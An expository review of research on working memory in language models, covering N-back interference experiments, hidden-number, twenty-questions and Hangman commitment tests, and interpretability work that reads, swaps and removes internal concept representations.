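On the interference account, the model finds the right letter, but the surrounding letters interfere with its decision. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that pretrained models encode several items in overlapping representations, so a correct answer requires suppressing the irrelevant ones. The models' errors were biased towards recent items, and suppressing information about the stimuli improved performance. A two-layer transformer trained on the tasks solved them perfectly, so the basic architecture does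 not impose the limit. But the precision account also predicts errors that favour neighbouring letters. Distinguishing the two accounts requires examining where the model attends on the trials it gets wrong.

### Fifteen models and their errors

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, did this with 15 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters with four lures. Gong filled in the correct answer after every earlier letter, so a model's own mistakes could not mislead it, as they had misled Gemma. Gong also checked whether the models were doing the wrong task. Another distance fitted the answers better than N in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more.

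The median score (d′) still fell, from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Even the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15. The errors were concentrated on lures. At N = 2, the median model answered "match" to 79 per cent of lures right next to the target and to 4 per cent of other non-matches.

To find the attention heads that matter for the task, Gong ran each model on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, and therefore in the correct answer. He then copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. At N = 2, copying a single head's output restored between 16 and 73 per cent of the difference in the answer, depending on the model. For the five most important heads, he compared the attention on the target's line of the prompt with the attention on the lines directly before and after it, and counted the heads as on target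 if neither of those lines received more attention.

In most of the smaller models, most misses (true matches that the model fails to report) occurred after attention had reached the matching letter, so imprecise attention does not explain them. The heads were off target on a median of only 16, 7 and 8 per cent of misses at N = 2, 3 and 4. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is a clear exception, with heads off target on 68 per cent of misses at N = 2 and 51 per cent at N = 3. GPT-2 Large had similar figures, but Gong left it out of the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines.

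The heads appear to search for the current letter wherever it occurs rather than count N places back. When there was no match and the model answered correctly, their attention was on the target line only about a quarter of the time. This also explains the results with lures, where a line next to the target, typically the one with the lure, received more attention than the target on 91 to 96 per cent of the false alarms. The precision account predicts the same pattern, so attention alone cannot be used to distinguish between the accounts for the most common kind of error.

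To reject a lure, a model needs information about how far back the matching letter appeared. Gong tested whether the residual stream contains this information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on it to tell matches from lures. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen match ranks above a randomly chosen lure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At N = 2, the models' preference for "match" over "no match" scored a median of 0.63, and the probe scored 1.00. At N = 3, the figures were 0.58 and 0.98. The probe also recognised 95 per cent of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches at N = 2, and 86 per cent at N = 3, though in the GPT-2 models the N = 3 figure was only between 53 and 69 per cent.

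So the models had usually computed whether the repeated letter was in the right place, but this had little effect on their answers. Because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, Gong also changed the activations to see what would improve performance.

### Sharpening attention and removing letters

Gong sharpened the attention of the top three heads by dividing their scores by 0.67 before the softmax. With scores of 4, 1 and 1, this raises the largest weight from 91 to 98 per cent. Sharpening raised the models' median d′ by only 0.05, while making the same heads' attention much more diffuse lowered it by 0.32. This suggests that their attention was already about as sharp as was useful.

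He also weakened the competing letters. He averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters to find the directions in the residual stream that encode which letter is present. For each answer, he then removed half of this letter information from every earlier item except the target, at every layer, without changing the position information. Median d′ rose by 0.60, and d′ rose in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect (−0.03), while removing the target's letter information instead of the competitors' lowered d′ by 1.54.

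The gain came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. Across N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23 to 9 per cent, while the hit rate rose only from 81 to 83 per cent. These rates correspond to a rise in d′ from about 1.6 to about 2.3. In Qwen2.5-14B, d′ on 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above the 2.42 that the model reached on 2-back without help.

Gong concludes that the models find the target but fail to read it out. The results are evidence against diffuse attention as the main problem, but they show less clearly that the readout is at fault. The intervention requires the experimenter to specify which letter is the target, which supplies part of the answer. It would also help a model that had attended to the wrong letter, because a weakened lure affects the answer less, however the model came to read it. Sharpening attention cannot correct a head that already attends more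 to the lure than to the target, because it only strengthens that bias. It is therefore hard to tell whether a lure error occurs because the model attended to the wrong letter or because it misjudged the letter it found. In Gong's replication, an intervention like the one Xiong and colleagues used, which removes a single direction at the answer positions, raised d′ by only 0.11.

The small transformers show when a limit on attention does apply. A model with one layer and no residual stream outputs a weighted average of letter vectors. Suppose the weights are fixed and there are two possible letters, a and b. The current letter contributes f(a) or f(b) to the decision and the target contributes g(a) or g(b). The two matching pairs then add up to

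f(a) + g(a) + f(b) + g(b),

and so do the two non-matching pairs, which means that matches cannot score higher than non-matches on average. The model has to do the comparison through the attention weights themselves, by attending differently when the letters match, and its d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. With a second layer and a residual stream, the first layer can fetch the letter from N places back and the second can compare it with the current one. Models of this kind that learned their own encoding of position had a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. The pretrained models had between 6 and 48 layers, so they had the depth for this solution, but training on ordinary text hadn't led them to it.

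### What the limit is a limit on

Every letter was still in the models' context and key-value cache, whether the errors came from attention, readout or both. Performance improved when Gong deleted information, which one wouldn't expect if the models had stored too little. A human-like capacity curve can therefore arise without any loss from storage, and it isn't evidence that a system keeps the letters active between their appearance and their use. A flat curve wouldn't be evidence of this either, because the two-layer transformers produce one by fetching the letter anew at each step.

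Gong's comparison with an LSTM shows that similar declines in score can have different causes. An LSTM trained on the same task with a carried state of 512 numbers solved it at every N. With only 32 numbers, its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N increased, probably because the state was too small, since a larger one removed the decline. A transformer's scores can fall in much the same way even when every letter is still available to it.

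"Working-memory limit" can still be a fair description of the transformer result. In psychology, executive-attention theory holds that human capacity limits come less from storage than from the difficulty of keeping attention on relevant items when others interfere. On that theory, people also make lure errors because remembered items compete when they are needed. Xiong and colleagues and Gong can reasonably say that language models have a similar limit on selecting and using items. N-back then tests updating and use, two of the features in the definition of working memory, but not maintenance.

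It is less clear how widely the limit applies. Gong studied one task with artificial sequences, and his models are small or old by current standards. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten human memory tasks to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All nine scored close to the maximum, including on N-back from 1 to 3. Some had only 8 billion parameters, so size can't fully explain the decline in other experiments, and the test format probably matters a good deal. The models also did well at reversing digits, unlike those in *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs*. A score near the maximum at N = 3 doesn't rule out a decline at larger N, as the results for Llama 3.1 70B show.

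Interference also appears in a task closer to ordinary use. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) repeatedly updated the values of several keys in a model's input and asked only for each key's final value. Accuracy fell as outdated values accumulated, even in models with more than 600 billion parameters.

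## Memory tests whose answer is kept out of the text

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The object never appears in the conversation, so a language model playing the first role can't look it up as it can look up a letter in N-back. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chat model in this role has not fixed an object when it says it has thought of one. On their account, it generates each answer on the fly to agree with the earlier ones, and each answer rules out some of the objects it could still name at the end.

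Shanahan and colleagues described a way to check whether the model has settled on an object during the guessing game. The guesser gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one, and the guesser regenerates that reply. Sometimes the model then names a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. Both replies follow the same text, so the model can't have settled beforehand on an object that determined both. However, Shanahan and colleagues don't report how often the object changes, and the frequency matters. If a model named an apple in 98 of 100 regenerated replies and a pear in two, a settled choice with a little randomness in the sampling would describe the result better than an open set of candidates.

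They also noted that the shortcoming is easy to overcome, because the model could record an object in an internal monologue that the user doesn't see. Many models now write hidden reasoning before they reply. A test's result can therefore depend on whether the model has a chance to write this reasoning and whether the software keeps it.

### A number between one and ten

Huang, Sun and colleagues measure latent state persistence, which they define as the ability to set up an internal variable, maintain it and manipulate it over several steps of an interaction without writing it into the context. Their paper, *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2026), is the newest version of the one in which they denied that models have human-like working memory.

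Their first test begins with an instruction to think of an integer between 1 and 10 and not to name it. A reply follows in which the assistant confirms that it has thought of one, and then the user asks whether the number is, say, 4. Huang and colleagues put this question to 17 models for each of the ten numbers, 200 times per number and each time in a new conversation. If a model has fixed on some number x and reports it honestly, it answers "yes" when i = x and "no" otherwise. Whatever its preferences P(x) among the numbers, the ten "yes" rates must then add up to one:

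$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{x=1}^{10} P(x) \sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}[i = x] = 1$$

Seven of the models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never answered "yes" in 2,000 trials, so their sum was 0. The sum was 0.640 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.980 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 1.195 for Llama 3.1 405B. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models judge how likely a guess is to be right. Any single guess has one chance in ten, so "no" is usually the more plausible reply. When the models did say "yes", it was mostly to seven, which people also tend to choose when asked to pick a number.

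A sum of zero is evidence that the model did not both fix a choice and report it honestly, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't show which of the two is missing. A number could be present in the model's activations even if a general tendency to say "no" determines the reply. Similarly, the models in Gong's N-back experiments computed position information but made little use of it.

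### What a sum of one would show

A model that answers "yes" at random 10 per cent of the time also has a sum of 10 × 0.1 = 1, although it has chosen nothing. Adding up averages hides what a committed player would do, which is to accept exactly one of the ten numbers. Ten independent answers of this random kind contain exactly one "yes" in

10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 38.7 per cent

of runs. They contain none in 34.9 per cent and two or more in 26.4 per cent.

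Two of the models passed the sum criterion. Llama 3.1 8B's sum was close to one, and GPT-4o's was 1.085, which is only about one and a half standard errors above one, given 200 trials per number. But when Huang and colleagues changed the range, GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. A model is unlikely to keep a number in mind for the range 1 to 10 but not for 1 to 9, so GPT-4o's sum near one looks like a coincidence.

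The experiment also allows a stricter test than the sum. All the trials for a given range opened with the same text, so a model's cache at the end of the acknowledgement was the same in all 2,000 trials. If it contained a definite choice, it contained the same choice every time. A committed and honest model should therefore accept one number in all 200 of that number's trials and never accept the other nine. GPT-4o accepted 7 in 60.5 per cent of the trials that asked about it, 6 in 20 per cent and 8 in 12.5 per cent.

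The pattern became much sharper when Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is sampled. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o accepted 7 in 89.5 per cent of trials and almost nothing else except 6, and its acceptance rates summed to 0.985. A model that had committed to 7 would produce similar figures, but so would a model that had learned in training to say "yes" to 7 because people so often pick it. The second model would not need to hold any number in memory before the question mentioned one.

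Asking about all ten numbers in a single conversation would show directly whether the model accepts exactly one. But the model could accept exactly one every time without having a secret number, because its earlier answers would be in the context. After answering "yes" to 4, it could reject the rest, and after nine rejections, it could accept the last number by elimination.

Another complication is that the experimenters supplied the sentence in which the assistant claims to have thought of a number. The model could still have chosen one, because it computes activations for supplied tokens just as it does for its own, and it could represent a number at those positions. The supplied sentence matters more for models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series, which normally write hidden reasoning before a reply and might have written down a number there. Huang and colleagues take these models'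 poor sums as a sign that reasoning doesn't close the gap, but in this test the models could begin reasoning only after the user had asked about a particular number, so they couldn't use it to record a choice beforehand.

### Contradictions in a long game

The second test resembles twenty questions, except that every question is a comparison. The model supposedly has an object in mind and has to say whether it is heavier than an elephant, longer than a pencil, harder than a brick and so on, for up to 250 questions. The comparisons come from rankings of 60 objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The model fails a game once none of the 60 objects fits all its answers, for example after it has called its object both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini failed all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o failed 173 of 200, after about 75 questions.

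Huang and colleagues read the models' eventual contradictions as evidence that they play without a fixed object. They reason that a player with a fixed object only has to compare it with the one in the question, which is no harder at question 200 than at question 2, while a player without one has to reconcile each new answer with all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. But contradictions also accumulate if a player has a fixed object and sometimes gets a comparison wrong. A player who errs on one comparison in a hundred has only an 8 per cent chance of making 250 comparisons without an error (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

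The control condition, which stated the object in every question, shows how much such errors matter. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games, compared with 173 when the object was not stated, a drop barely larger than chance could produce. Density became the most common source of contradictions, rising from 27 games to 55. This may be because it is unclear where a guitar or a television belongs on a scale that runs from air to gold.

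Stating the object had a clearer effect when the prompt also contained the correct rankings, reducing the failures from 194 to 145. The missing object therefore seems to cause some of the contradictions. The remaining 145 failures occurred with both the object and the rankings in the context, so a lack of internal working memory can't explain them.

A long game without contradictions would not show that the model had an object in mind either, because the model can consult its earlier answers in the text. Huang and colleagues make this point about the 27 games that GPT-4o completed.

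### A trick with four numbers

The third test is a routine of the kind that stage magicians use. The model supposedly chooses four numbers and applies a series of instructions to them. Suppose they are 2, 5, 7 and 4. The player first repeats them, which gives

2, 5, 7, 4, 2, 5, 7, 4,

and then moves a few from the front to the end. Moving one gives

5, 7, 4, 2, 5, 7, 4, 2.

Next, the player inserts the first three numbers somewhere in the middle, so that a 2 comes to the front while the other 2 stays at the end. The player sets the front number aside. The remaining instructions rearrange and remove the other numbers until only one is left, which always matches the one set aside. The model then has to name both, and Huang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the two numbers matched.

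Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B did best, with 26.0 per cent of 150 trials correct. Llama 3.1 8B reached 13.3 per cent, and the other models that gave scorable answers stayed below 6 per cent. Reasoning models did far better in several cases, with o3-mini correct in 96.7 per cent of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in all of them. Huang and colleagues argue that these models bypass the problem by using their hidden reasoning as a scratchpad. That seems right, because DeepSeek-R1 could pick four numbers after the last question, work through the whole routine in writing and report the result, without having held any numbers in memory during the earlier turns.

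The low scores are harder to interpret. A model can be right without tracking anything if it gives the same favourite number twice. If it names seven 60 per cent of the time in each answer, independently, the two answers match in at least 36 per cent of trials. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini were sevens. The routine also requires a long computation. When Huang and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason in writing, the models could choose four numbers and write them down, but they still scored only 3.3 to 32.7 per cent, so they would have done badly even with a perfect memory.

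Still, keeping the answer out of the text rules out the easiest explanation for a success, that the model looked it up. It also exposes a kind of false statement that N-back can't. An assistant may naturally write "I've thought of a number", but the first test gives good reason not to treat this as a report of a choice. Huang and colleagues also conclude that transformers differ fundamentally from human cognition in their architecture. Answers from 17 models from 2024 and 2025 can't establish that, because they don't separate what the architecture permits from what training produced.

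### Hangman

A later study, *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), used a game in which contradictions are easier to detect. Models hosted Hangman, picking a secret word and showing where each correctly guessed letter belonged. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All the candidates, including the revealed word, fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, and a medical trainee asked about symptoms.

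They tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, both families of open reasoning models, in 50 games per condition. The ranges below cover all four models.

| What the model could use at each turn | Hangman, passed | Hidden illness, passed |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The public conversation and notes from an existing memory system | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Its own hidden reasoning from all earlier turns | 82–98% | 16–82% |
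| Private notes that a separate step rewrites after each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems helped little because they mostly stored what the conversation already contained, such as the letters guessed. Qwen3 32B was the only model that did badly at the illness task even with its hidden reasoning, and it tended to reveal the illness to the user.

The successful conditions all put the secret into the model's context as text that the user can't see but the model can read like any other earlier tokens. These results show that a model can use a recorded secret, which is what a developer of a tutoring program needs to know, but not that it can retain one that was never written down.

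Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model restricted to the public conversation can't answer consistently with a fixed secret if the conversation leaves that secret undetermined. Suppose two words fit the game so far and the next guess is a letter that only one of them contains. The model has to answer "yes" if the secret is the first word and "no" if it is the second. Its input is the same in both cases, so its answer probabilities are too, and they can't satisfy both requirements.

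This argument assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same public text. A model that used "planet" in every game would be a counterexample to the theorem, since all its answers would fit that word and the guesser couldn't deduce it from the rules until late in the game. (GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word.) The proof rules out only a secret that differs between games with identical public text. The design therefore doesn't make low pass rates inevitable, and training could in principle raise them without any private notes.

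In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tried the game on three commercial chat services. Gemini 3 displayed summaries of its hidden reasoning, and the first summary gave the secret word as "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A. Gemini had written down its first word, but the reasoning that contained it was apparently no longer available on the next turn. The failure was a loss of context rather than a failure to maintain something that was never written.

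When the user pressed them, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all said that they had no stored word. These statements add little evidence, because the user had asked the models to admit it if they couldn't see the word in the conversation, and a model's later denial that it chose a word is no more reliable than its earlier claim that it did.

### Many continuations from one opening

Regenerating the answer in twenty questions and branching the game in Hangman are the same method, and an experimenter can extend it into a better test of commitment. The experimenter tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "Done", and lets the model write that reply itself, with hidden reasoning switched off. The experimenter then starts many separate continuations from that point, each with a different question. One question is what the number is, ten are whether it is 1, whether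 it is 2 and so on, and others are whether it is odd, whether it is above five or what it equals after adding 20. No continuation contains the answers from another, so the model can't use them to stay consistent. If it has settled on 4 and can report it, all the answers should be consistent with 4.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that if the software always picks the most probable token, restarting from any point in the model's output reproduces the rest of that output. These continuations agree because the process is deterministic, whether or not the model had settled on anything early. The experimenter should therefore ask different questions in the continuations, and either sample each answer many times or compute the probability of every possible answer directly.

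Zhang and colleagues used the direct calculation to study when an answer settles. In one of their tasks, Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in a reply of five lines with the verdict at the end. At each token they computed

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

for the verdict the model would give if it had to give it at that point. They counted the answer as settled once one side had at least 88 per cent of the probability and the preference didn't change again. This happened 17 tokens before the verdict on average, and 31 tokens before it in a different arithmetic task, where it also happened before wrong verdicts. An answer can therefore be predictable well before it appears in the text. The four numbers stayed in the context throughout, however, so the model could have worked out the same preference anew at every token.

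A single opening isn't enough, because a model with a fixed preference for seven would pass. The experimenter should repeat the test with openings that differ in irrelevant ways, such as the user's name or some small talk before the instruction. If the number is always seven, a trained disposition is the simplest explanation. If the number changes between openings but stays the same in all the continuations of each, that would be much better evidence that the model had computed something specific to the context. This result would also be unlikely to occur by chance. A model that names a number at random and says "yes" 10 per cent of the time would accept the number it named and no other in 3.9 per cent of cases (0.387 × 0.1), and would do so for three openings in a row about 6 times in 100,000.

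The last requirement is a comparison condition with the same openings and questions but with the chosen number written in the context, to measure how well the model answers when it can look the number up. GPT-4o failed 158 times even when the object was stated, so its 173 failures without a stated object are weak evidence about memory. If a model answered nearly every question correctly with the number written down but contradicted itself without it, the missing text would be a much better explanation for the contradictions.

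Failing this test would be evidence that the model has not settled on a number that governs its answers. It wouldn't show that training could never produce such a number, or that the activations held no trace of a preferred one. The test is also stricter than any a person could be given, because nobody can return a person to exactly the same state and ask a different question. We therefore don't know how often people who say they have picked a number would pass.

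Passing such a test would not show when the model made its choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. It criticises an experiment in which Luo and colleagues branched a guessing game at successive turns, asked each time for the secret value, and interpreted the shifting answers as a shifting belief. Shkolnikov objects that the question adds tokens to the context, so the answer shows what the model favours after reading the question, not what it held before.

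This objection applies even to perfectly consistent answers. Suppose a model uses a learned rule to derive its number from the user's name, but only when a question requires it. Every continuation of the same opening would give the same number, and a different name would give a different one. The model would pass the test, although it had not chosen a number when it wrote "Done" and kept nothing afterwards except the text.

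Alternatively, the model might compute the number while it writes "Done", leave it in the cache at that position and retrieve it directly when a question arrives. Storing and later using an unwritten choice this way would at least partly meet the definition of latent state persistence, but it wouldn't be active maintenance. The answers would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network, such as decoding the number before anyone asks for it.

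## Experiments that read or replace internal representations

In a small experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a user message telling it to think of an item from some category and not reveal it yet. They read the activations at the words of that message, before the model had written anything, and checked for the item it later named. The item was at or near the top of the readout in the finished chat model, but typically not in the base model, the version before its training as an assistant.

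*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this for only seven prompts, and counts the item's best rank anywhere in the message. The result could also arise because the model strongly favours one answer. If a model nearly always says "soccer" when asked for a sport, the word "sport" may activate "soccer" in every conversation, whether or not its later answer depends on that activation. To test for that dependence, researchers have to change activations as well as read them.

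### What the Jacobian lens measures

The Jacobian lens estimates what an activation disposes a model to say. Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and change one of its numbers slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and, by way of attention, to later positions, where it alters the final vectors from which the model computes its next tokens. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. If raising the seventh number by 0.01 raises the twelfth number of a final vector by 0.003, the entry for that pair is 0.3. The researchers averaged such tables over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

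$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here t′ stands for position t itself and every later position in the same text. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average table and treat the result as if it were a final vector:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

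The function norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The output is a ranked list of tokens. Each token has a direction in the residual stream, and an activation scores highly for "orange" if it points strongly along the "orange" direction.

The lens averages over many texts to separate a general disposition to say a word from the word's use in a particular text. Because the average includes later positions, the lens picks out activations that tend to affect what the model says further on. But a tendency across 1,000 texts is no evidence that a later position read a given activation in a given text.

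The lens can identify only concepts with single-token names, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. However, it does not seem to be specific to Anthropic's models, because Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His replication appeared alongside comments by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

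### Arithmetic during copying

The researchers also told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied the sentence about the painting. The model wrote only the sentence. At the token "ook", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven" at later layers still.

The reappearance of nine in the middle of the copied sentence suggests that the model did the calculation again at "ook", since it would not have needed nine there if it had worked out seven while reading the instruction and kept it. The model can do several steps of arithmetic at a single position. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of its readout at the last position before the answer was 21, then 42, then 49 as the layers went up. Replacing 21 or 42 with another number changed the answer only around the layer where that number had appeared.

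But copying could produce the same order. Suppose the model computed nine at one layer of the instruction's last position and seven a few layers higher. A later position can read each value only in layers above the one that computed it, so nine would also appear before seven at "ook". Under either explanation, the model would be attending back to the instruction, and "painting" and "hung" would not need to carry any information forward.

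The success rates don't show whether the model held the target continuously, because the researchers counted a trial as a success if the target topped the readout even once, at any layer of any copied position. They also tested prompts that mentioned the target without any instruction to think about it. The target appeared in the readout on most of these trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it raised the rate only modestly. Much of what looks like deliberate holding may therefore come from simply having the word in the context.

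The model has some control over these contents. The target appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt merely mentioned it. When the prompt told the model not to think about the target ("whatever you do, do not think about ..."), the target appeared about as often as it did after a mere mention.

### Replacing one concept with another

To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers exchanged one for another. Let V contain the directions for two words, say "soccer" and "rugby", and let c hold the amount of each in the activation h. The swap is

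$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where σ exchanges the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby" then has 1 and 5, and everything outside these two directions stays the same. Before the swap, Sonnet 4.5 said that the sport it had thought of was soccer. Afterwards it said rugby.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, considers the alternative that the representation tracks the model's reasoning without affecting it, as a scoreboard tracks a game. In that case, editing the representation would have left the answer at "soccer". The argument is sound. Across 14 categories, the swapped-in word reached the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

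The directions that the lens reads also affect such reports far more than their share of the variance suggests. To build a full representation of each concept, the researchers averaged activations from before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split this representation into the part that a few lens directions can express, which made up 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part put the new word among the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5 per cent.

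Swaps also change answers that depend on an unspoken intermediate step. The model answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, but "6" when the internal representation of "spider" is swapped for that of "ant". In 50 questions of this kind, the swap made the new answer the most likely one 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, as expected if the model looks up the number of legs only after identifying the animal. This is evidence against the explanation that the direction for "ant" simply contains some "6".

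These results are strong evidence that the model holds and uses content it has not written. The most interesting case for claims about persistence is a rhyming couplet. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing the internal representation of "fight" with that of "light" made the line end in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

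The researchers made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show whether the model forms a plan at the start of the line and keeps it until the end, or works it out again at each word. The swap would affect the plan in either case. To test whether the early plan governs the later words, an experimenter would have to change it only at the start of the line.

### Removing the contents

Removing the contents affects some abilities much more than others. The researchers deleted the ten most active lens directions at every position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage were essentially unaffected, while summaries and translations became worse than those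 of an intact Haiku 4.5.

The model's performance on school mathematics problems held up substantially better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers conclude that writing replaces what the model would otherwise have to carry in its internal workspace. That is plausible, but when the model answers directly, it carries much of this information between layers, perhaps within a single position. An intermediate result that one layer writes and a later layer uses meets part of the definition of working memory, because the model keeps it available for further processing, though it doesn't have to last beyond a single token.

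One experiment does involve a delay. Dehaene and colleagues suggested testing the model with trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two stimuli separated by a second or two. They hold that people need conscious access to connect stimuli across such a gap, because people must keep the first stimulus active until the second arrives. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, then proposed a version for language models. The first word of a sequence determines the last (if "violin" comes first, "river" comes last), and the number of irrelevant words between them varies. In preliminary results, deleting the lens contents made the model worse at completing the sequence over longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

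A transformer doesn't need to carry "violin" across the gap, because the word is still in the context. Longer gaps also add words that compete with "violin" when the model attends to earlier words, and the deletion may interfere with choosing among them. N-back errors similarly occur even though every letter is still available. Deleting the contents only at the irrelevant words would be a better test, because it would leave the model's processing of the first and last words intact.

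### How much is active at one position

The researchers estimated capacity by rebuilding each activation from as few lens directions as possible. About 25 directions improved the reconstruction more than random ones did, and together they explained less than a tenth of the activation's variance. Dehaene and colleagues note that 25 is more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, but suspect that many of the 25 words describe aspects of one idea.

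Experiments with word lists support this suspicion. The model read 80 words, and at each comma the researchers checked which of them ranked in the readout's top 25. With unrelated words, only about six of the words already read made the top 25 at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. With 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. Since the model could not have remembered words it hadn't read, the readout must have reflected the category rather than the individual items.

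Words from the current category stayed in the readout long after the model had processed them, but when the category changed, for instance from animals to colours, the earlier words disappeared within a few tokens. This displacement of old material by new resembles a limited working memory. However, the displaced words were still in the text and the cache, so the limit applies to what is active at one position, not to what the model can retrieve.

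The model also does slightly worse when it has to hold two things at once. The researchers asked it to copy a sentence while concentrating either on citrus fruits and farm animals or on citrus fruits and 3² − 2. When one of the two concepts was among the top ten words at a token, the other was too in 46 per cent of cases, close to the 53 per cent expected if they didn't affect each other. A concept and the answer to the calculation shared a token in only 9 per cent of cases, against an expected 29 per cent. In the published example, fruit appeared at the token "ook" and the answer at "on". The answer appeared at some point in the copied sentence in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only extra task.

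This alternation is hard to reconcile with literal active maintenance, which would keep the fruit represented at every token. When the model held two concepts, neither appeared in the readout at "on". The fruit might have been represented there too weakly for the lens to detect, or a relay might have skipped that position, since attention can jump over tokens. But we would also expect this alternation if the model attended to the instruction at only some positions.

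### The instruction is still in the context

During the copying, every copied token can still attend to the instruction to think about citrus fruits or work out the sum. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports no control that blocks this access. The prompts that only mention the target show how much the instruction's wording matters, but they also leave the target in the context. The researchers did not delete the representation of "orange" during the copying to see whether a later answer about it would change. The copying experiments show what is present at a position, and the swaps show, in other tasks, that such content can affect the output. Neither shows whether the orange-related content at "wall" came from "ook" or from the instruction.

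The paper argues that attention relieves the model's workspace of the need to maintain and propagate state, which is a reason to expect retrieval from the instruction. Dehaene and colleagues consider the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference from the brain, where recurrent loops keep the contents of the workspace active. They add that a model partly makes up for this by reading back its own output token by token.

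One experiment in the paper examines how content moves between positions. The researchers switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best suited to copying lens directions from one position to another. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 words at a position stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent when random heads were switched off. So part of what the lens shows at a position comes from other positions. Switching off these heads affects both direct retrieval and relay, because they would carry "orange" to "wall" from either the instruction or "ook".

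The clearest evidence that a later position can use content that does not appear in the text comes from adding a concept to a model's activations. The researchers told the model in the prompt that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and asked it to report what it noticed. They added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations at the user's message. In most trials the model named the word, and only at the point in its reply where the report was due. When the researchers switched off the copying heads, the rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent.

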